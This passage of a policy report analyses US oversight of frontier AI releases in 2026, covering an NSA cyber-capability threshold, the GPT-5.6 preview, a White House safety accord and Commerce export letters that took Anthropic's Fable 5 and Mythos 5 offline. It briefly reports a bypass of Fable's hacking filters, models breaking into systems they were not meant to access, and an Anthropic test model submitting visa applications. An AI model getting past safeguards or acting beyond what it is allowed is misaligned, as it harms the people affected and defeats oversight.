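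Defence agencies also took part in this system through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up this interagency group in November 2024 and chaired it. The founding members from the Defence Department were the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The others were the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. The membership may have changed since the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025.

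The NSA contributed expertise to the task force, which had a civilian chair. The June order roughly reverses these roles for cyber capabilities, since the NSA's director makes the determination and the civilian testers advise on the design through NIST. CAISI's agreements still cover other dangers that the order's threshold leaves out, such as help with biological weapons.

The James Madison Institute cites an alternative to the order, proposed by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Developers would share any model with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before public release, and the government would use existing channels to respond to what it found. This would have needed no new law. The institute preferred it to a "regulatory choke point", which it expected later administrations to use for political ends.

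### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in a limited preview, although it had planned to open them to everyone. In an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

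OpenAI complied reluctantly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his post about the launch with "Bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government to reach general availability "as fast as we can". On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

Accounts differ on how the partners were chosen. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which may mean only that it sent officials a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as entities vetted by the federal government, and OpenAI as acting under pressure. Officials would have known who had the models either way, but if they vetted the partners, they could presumably also have turned some away.

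In either case, the preview didn't follow the procedure in section 3. The framework wasn't due for another five weeks. The order provides for government access first, then a partner stage, and leaves the date of public release to the developer. Here, officials asked for the partner stage and, if Axios was right, decided when it could end. It isn't clear whether the NSA had found GPT-5.6 to be a covered model, or even whether a defence agency made the request. OpenAI and Altman referred only to the US government, and Axios to the Trump administration.

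This comes closest to the fourth power on the first section's scale, where an objection delays a release while officials discuss it. But no published rule gave anyone that power, and OpenAI could in principle have refused.

Outsiders know much less about reviews of later models. The White House hasn't disclosed when companies were to start using the framework, so if a developer launches a model without mentioning a review, the model may have passed quickly, scored below the threshold or never entered the scheme. GPT-5.6 is therefore an important case, but it is slightly hard to generalise from because its review happened before officials had finished the rules.

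### The charge of de facto licensing

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the launch, Dean Ball saw the preview as confirming his earlier argument that the order was setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The government had since made Anthropic withdraw public access to its Fable model, and now it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Ball was most troubled that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had prompted the order.

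Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, makes a similar criticism from the other side of American politics. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic's models showed every other developer what might happen if it refused. OpenAI received its request two weeks later, and Conner is certain it had taken note.

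Conner worries about favouritism as much as delay. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. It could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. Conner doesn't claim that any of this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But developers and voters would struggle to find out if such things did happen, which is a fair objection to a secret procedure even if the people running it are honest.

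The administration answers that the scheme is voluntary. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the ban on reading the order as authority for licensing. It contrasts the scheme with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" and adds that Trump's officials are "not in the business of picking winners and losers". This describes the order's text accurately, but the fact sheet came out before the export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview, so it doesn't address complaints about either.

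A licence normally means that a company needs permission and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. The order requires no permission and sets no penalty. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI received a request, waited 12 days and then got something that Axios described much like permission. The penalty can only be inferred from what happened to Anthropic. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI news site Transformer, called that action arbitrary because it followed no formal testing or agreed thresholds. One company's wait is not much evidence for a standing system, but a company with billions of dollars tied up in a launch needs few examples before it starts treating requests as orders. Ball and Conner are right that "voluntary" poorly describes what happened to OpenAI, but it is unproven that every covered model now gets the same treatment.

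Any threat behind the pressure came from the Commerce Department's export powers and the White House's evident willingness to use them. The NSA can't stop a release on its own, but its threshold can identify the models that officials with stronger powers should worry about, so a developer whose model exceeds it has good reason to be nervous.

### Proposals to change the scheme

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants to keep the order but fix two weaknesses. In its paper of 9 October, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. She also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

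For the first problem, she proposes that the Defence Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These non-profit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government and already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. For the second problem, she proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions those partners perform.

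An extra assessor would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defence Department. Those contracts also weaken her case for independence. A laboratory that depends on the department's money can risk annoying OpenAI, but it may hesitate to tell the NSA's director that a benchmark is badly designed. Her plan would guard well against technical errors but less well against a defence agency expanding its role. The proposal for trusted partners would do more to prevent such expansion, because a civilian body would write the rules in public.

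Conner would rather have Congress take over. He wants hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview, followed by a law that might let the President restrict a dangerous model for a limited time. Any restriction, under whatever legal authority, would come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and Congress might be able to override it. He describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues, but doesn't discuss a role for defence agencies in either. After the Hugging Face hack, House members proposed a power to restrict risky models. That power could work without any review before release, and so without a classified threshold, whereas the American AI Security Act depends on such a review.

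### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, adding a second arrangement that relies mainly on companies to check themselves. "Super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI, and an order he issued the same day tells agencies to use it where the law allows. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI.

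Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. First, companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that break into systems they weren't meant to access. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, and none of the four layers involves a defence agency.

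The accord's first layer covers training, so it could catch something like the July hack of Hugging Face, which a review at release would have missed. But each company picks its own auditor under the accord, whereas the government runs the NSA's test.

Defence officials take part through the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but is not part of the Defence Department. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs, including Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The members named there include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth but not the NSA's director. Michael is also the Defence Department's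 chief technology officer, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, so one of the Force's leaders is responsible for the military's technological edge.

The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. The members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

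They also divided the work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, leads the committee on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on law enforcement. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, and is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

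*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case taken up by the Force's leaders concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders had already warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Michael can therefore collect the reports, but other agencies impose the penalties. For now there is no new legal duty to report, though the charter proposes studying one.

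On the scale of powers, Michael's committee would again give the Defence Department access, but to different information. Under section 3, the government gets a covered model for a few weeks before release. A reporting system would collect reports of problems with models at any time, including models no customer has ever used, and could cover more than cyber capabilities. If companies cooperate, defence officials could learn more from these reports than from the 30 days of access, but the system wouldn't let them hold a model back.

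The Force may still recommend something stronger. On 12 October, Kupor discussed how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check their work and pursue enforcement. He didn't name an agency to do the checking. CAISI would be an obvious choice, and so would the NSA for cyber capabilities, which would reopen the question of who tests and who decides. Kupor also opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that rival countries would carry on. Some Democrats doubted that the Force could achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, asked whether it was a public relations exercise.

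The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the Force's chairs met company leaders. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls these official deadlines for a nonbinding accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance. TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

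Those at the meeting also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries affecting encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA traditionally judges the strength of encryption, but the published accounts don't identify the agency that made this assessment.

None of the December commitments requires a company to show a model to the NSA, or to delay a release if its auditor finds a fault. The Force will have less than two weeks after the January deadline to find out whether the companies kept their commitments, unless Trump extends its 120 days.

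## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike the June order and the September accord, which depend on companies agreeing to take part, the private letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was binding. It barred foreigners from having the company's two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide the same evening. This is the strongest action the US government has taken against an AI model, and the Defence Department had no formal say in it.

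### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The company released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block requests that could help with hacking.

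The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before passing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the laws he was using but did not explain the danger.

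The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that other American companies could also be making an export whenever a foreign employee used software that sent requests to one of the models in the background.

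Officials and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the export order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

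On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after going through Amazon's report with officials. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

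That is a strong result if it holds up, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The result also doesn't fully address the government's worry, because a bypass that exposes only ordinary abilities still shows that someone got past the filter. Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find ways to unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities at once. It replies that no developer can make a model fully resistant, so a government that recalled models for narrow bypasses would have to recall all of them. Officials never published a standard for how serious a bypass has to be to justify a recall, so it is hard to say who was right.

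Concern about China may also have contributed to the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. An export control is a much better fit for that problem than for a faulty filter.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. His department had evaluated the "diversion risks" (that the model would reach the wrong users), and he had decided that safeguards were good enough for some partners to have Mythos 5. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions in the annex listing those partners, including large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. Fable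 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

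### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, lists Anthropic's commitments. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

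Anthropic's list is longer and more specific. Before it releases a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will help them test both. It will promptly tell officials about serious bypasses of safeguards and share its threat reports with them before publication. It will also give the government computing power for testing and joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

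Much of this resembles the voluntary framework under the June order. The main difference is that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments, as DW reported. Because the commitments cover future models, Anthropic could in principle lose foreign sales of Fable 5 over a dispute about an unreleased model. Declining to show the government a model is therefore riskier for Anthropic than for other developers, who can do so without breaking a promise.

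The settlement set no general rule. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the parties settled through private letters, so nobody outside knows what would trigger another order or end one. The think tank also worries that companies may become less open about the weaknesses they find, because the government took this product off the market after one company reported a weakness in another's safeguards. Officials would then know less than before.

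### How a private letter can impose a licence

An is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it, whereas export rules normally apply to everyone who sells a given item. In the letter, BIS tells the company that some export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no published draft or comment period. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The speed is sensible, because a rule that takes a year to write would come too late if officials learned that a shipment of chips was about to go to a front company.

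Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act. Under subsection (a) of that section, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads an interagency process with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify technologies that are essential to national security. Under subsection (b), the Commerce Secretary then controls the export of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

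The statute allows for letters, but on a plain reading only for technology that has been through the first stage, in which the Secretary of Defense and other officials take part. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process.

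The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that BIS wrote these rules to carry out an instruction from Congress to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence services. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The government's stated concern was therefore that military intelligence services in such countries would obtain the models.

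The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines its terms narrowly. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, and the text names Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use is the development, production, operation or repair of listed military items in support of such an organisation. China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, is not part of its armed services.

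Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has some basis, given reports of the models' offensive abilities. But Lutnick applied a rule about spies in about ten countries to every foreigner, and the firm knows of no precedent for that. The best defence of this breadth is probably that a GRU officer can open an account under a Canadian's name, and a company that can't tell them apart must exclude both to exclude the officer. That argument would also justify requiring licences worldwide for almost any online service a spy might find useful, though, which is much more than "specific exports" suggests.

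The choice of section 744.22 also meant that BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. A hospital in Toronto that wanted to use Fable 5 to check its software would have faced the same presumption as the military intelligence agencies, such as the GRU, that the rule was meant for.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a nurse in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model stays in its data centre and she receives a few paragraphs of text. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three candidates: the model's weights, access to the running model, and the text or code it produces.

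The weights are the easiest case, since sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might need some of those employees to repair the fault that worried the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees in his second letter.

The dispute is over whether access to a model counts as an export. An export inside the United States requires a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user's exchange with a model is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable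 user sees no weights, source code or architecture. On this view, the Commerce Department had no authority to cut off foreigners living in the United States.

Mayer Brown reaches a similar conclusion from the department's own record. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and not because they are sure the law falls short.

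The government's most promising answer concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. A foreign laboratory could use it to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it to object code, which a computer runs. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States.

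Distillation may well be easier than that kind of reverse engineering, but under the regulations a release depends mainly on what the foreigner receives, and little on what they might reconstruct from it. Officials who want to count distillation as a release would do better to change the rule than to reinterpret the existing one.

The government could also argue that the model's output is controlled technology. "Technology" in the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition. The user plainly receives each answer, so this argument avoids the difficulty over release. But it doesn't fit Lutnick's order, which put the licence requirement on the two models themselves and so covered harmless answers on the same terms as attack code. Mayer Brown notes that he never identified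 the controlled items the models were supposed to help develop, produce or use. Rozenshtein thought that a blanket ban could be defended only as a precaution, and only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

Under the existing rules, then, the department had a good claim to control the weights and an arguable claim to control some outputs, but a weak claim to control access in general, which it needed for a worldwide shutdown. Just Security did not object to is-informed letters in themselves, but considered the breadth of this one unprecedented and its secrecy harmful. It wanted the department to publish the threat, the steps that would remove it and the chance that other models would face the same treatment. It added that without wider safety rules, officials may be able to act only through private orders to one company at a time.

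A more orderly approach, which Mayer Brown suggests, would be for BIS to publish the technical features that worry it in a holding category of its control list, so every developer would know what triggers controls. The nearest equivalent was a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list, but this administration's BIS rescinded it in May 2025 as a burden on innovation.

The order also raises a First Amendment question, because it stopped people from receiving text. The encryption export rules of the 1990s raised a related question about source code. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and sanctions law has a stronger exemption for "informational materials". The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes both as protecting the free flow of information. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23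 June and argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. But that exemption belongs to a statute that Lutnick didn't use. He lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which removed much of the company's reason to pursue the claim.

### Ordinary licence review

An is-informed letter determines whether a company needs a licence, but the decision to grant one follows a separate procedure, in which the Defense Department has had a formal role for decades. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gave the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the authority to review any application for a dual-use export licence submitted to the Commerce Department. A disagreement over an application can go through three committees to the President.

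| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce sends out the application | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendation | State, Defense and Energy each advise approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom Commerce appoints, decides | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote by majority | 11 | 69 |
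| Second appeal | The head of a department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote by majority | 11 | 85 |
| Third appeal | The head of a department that disagrees writes to the President | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to the 90 calendar days that the order allows for an application to be resolved or referred to the President. Cases can take longer because the 90 days do not include time officials spend waiting for missing information, checking a foreign buyer or seeking assurances from another government.

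The Defense Technology Security Administration, an office on the policy side of the Defence Department and separate from the NSA, handles most of this work for the department. Its engineers and licensing staff look at what an item can do, who wants it and where it might go next. They consult the armed services, draft the department's recommendation and argue for it in the Operating Committee. They often ask for conditions, such as a limit on who may use a machine, rather than a refusal.

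Of the six powers in the first section, the department has the fourth, an objection it can appeal upwards, and gains the fifth, a vote, once a dispute leaves the Operating Committee. It has no veto. If Defense alone opposes the sale of a machine tool to a factory in Turkey, it can lose in the Operating Committee on day 53, among the assistant secretaries on day 69 and in the cabinet on day 85. The factory goes without the tool throughout the dispute, and the manufacturer may have lost the order by the end.

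The procedure also limits how a department can object. A recommendation to deny must include reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If a department doesn't answer within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone formally acting in such a post, may bring the first appeal, so a junior analyst can't hold up a licence for months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA sit on all three bodies without a vote, so uniformed officers advise while the civilian Secretary of Defense or his deputies decide how to vote. Clinton (1995) told Congress that he wanted a process "more efficient and transparent for exporters", and this one was both, compared with the June letters.

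The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used to have a vote as well. Congress created the agency in 1961, and it prepared for and managed American participation in disarmament talks, carried out research and worked on systems for checking compliance, according to the U.S. Code. Its director was the principal adviser to the Secretary of State and the President on disarmament under the White House's *Executive Order 11044* (1962). Clinton's 1995 order gave the agency the same right as the Defence Department to review licence applications, and a seat on all three bodies. *Executive Order 13117* (Clinton, 1999) removed its vote when the government merged it into the State Department.

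For about three years, an American approval procedure for dual-use technology had a member whose main job was arms control. That member could ask whether an export would make a future agreement harder to reach, and could take the question to the President if the other members weren't interested. The State Department can still raise the question, but it has only one vote and must also weigh other concerns, such as an ally's wish to buy the product and a trade dispute with that ally's neighbour.

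### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the June order to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters don't require sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, and that "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence.

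Kessler is right that Clinton's order covers licence applications and doesn't mention letters. But that answer doesn't settle whether the emerging-technology statute required something more, which the four House members had already asked Lutnick.

He also denied that the order was "based on a phone call", after a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. By his account, then, both the evidence and the decision came from inside the Commerce Department. CAISI's reported praise for Fable's safeguards seems slightly inconsistent with its evaluation being the basis for the order. The testers may have thought the safeguards excellent but still not good enough for a model this capable.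 Outsiders can't check, because officials haven't published the assessment.

In principle, the Defence Department could have intervened later, through licence review. Had Anthropic applied for a licence to serve the hospital in Toronto, the Commerce Department would have referred the application to it within nine days, and the Defense Technology Security Administration could have objected. But reviewing applications one at a time would not have worked for a product for the general public. Lutnick restored access by exempting a list of partners and then dropping the licence requirement, so the departments' right to review licences did not affect the outcome either.

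The government has therefore given defence agencies a defined role in procedures that can't stop a release, but it took its strongest action through a procedure that doesn't include them. The NSA's director can decide which models get a closer review, and the Defence Department can dispute the export of a machine tool for 90 days. The Commerce Secretary did not have to consult either of them before imposing a rule that took two frontier models offline within hours.

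The Defence Department could have influenced the order informally. It had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting the department's blacklisting in court when the letter came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and wrote that it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". Just Security recorded speculation that the government was singling the company out. Hegseth's reaction shows that he agreed with the order, not that he asked for it, and Kessler's testimony points to the Commerce Department as its source.

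Hegseth approved of the order, so his department's lack of a formal say did not harm it this time, but it might next time. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who had been using the models. If the NSA thought a similar order would leave friendly networks exposed, it could call the Commerce Secretary, but it would have no right to delay the order or appeal it.

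Kessler also linked the letter to the voluntary framework. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they don't follow the path in the June order. An NSA finding that a model is above the threshold could therefore prompt another letter.

### Which kind of control it was

The five tests from the second section give mixed results. Legally, the order bound Anthropic as an exporter and left Americans free to use both models, as export controls do, but in practice every American customer lost access too. According to the regulation Lutnick cited, the order guarded against misuse by foreign military intelligence. But the order was reportedly a response to a bypass of Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a Russian officer. If the bypass was the real concern, the danger was the kind that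 a security review deals with.

The Commerce Department checked compliance and could seek penalties, as it would for any export. But an export control normally ends with a licence or a change to the control list. This one ended after Anthropic had repaired its filter, government testers had examined the repair and the company had made promises about its conduct. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Lutnick described the work as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick had approved a product, whereas officials who license exports approve a buyer or a destination.

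The order was legally an export control but served as a security review. This mismatch explains much of what went wrong, because officials worried about a filter could only bar people by nationality. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. Under a separate statute for security reviews, officials could have told Anthropic to fix the filter within a week and left the model running, or ordered it shut down for everyone and explained why.

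The export order did not meet any of the tests for arms control. It targeted China and Russia, which accepted no limits in return, and it did not restrict how American forces could use either model. When Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June, US government agencies were among the first to get it.

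## Precedents where defence agencies reviewed civilian knowledge

Defence agencies had a say over what American civilians could publish or sell long before there were AI models to test. They have reviewed patent applications, photographs taken from space and academic papers on cryptography. Their powers ranged from offering advice to barring an inventor from disclosing an invention for decades. The government has greatly loosened its controls on cryptography and satellite photographs since the 1990s, but the number of patent applications it keeps secret is still growing.

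### Academic papers on cryptography

Until the 1970s, the NSA had a near-monopoly in the United States on cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them. Then university researchers began to invent and publish strong codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the agency feared foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't read, notice the weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something about American ones. The last worry was serious because code machines stay in use for decades. Some of the equipment in service in 1982 dated from just after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

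Cryptography was on the United States Munitions List, so the government could already threaten to prosecute anyone who exported it without the licence required by the Arms Export Control Act. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, planned a symposium with several papers on new methods of encryption. The Stanford researcher Martin Hellman was among the presenters, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn that the presentations could lead to prosecution.

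The IEEE went ahead. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would support them in court, and the government did nothing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which began a study late in 1977 after several allegations that the NSA was harassing researchers, found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

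The NSA also tried to influence research through its funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, agreed to show the NSA any proposals on cryptography, but it would not accept advice to refuse a grant unless the NSA gave reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would probably harm national security, and suggested that they discuss NSA funding instead. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classifying, while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that clause and negotiated different wording.

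These quarrels led the American Council on Education to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

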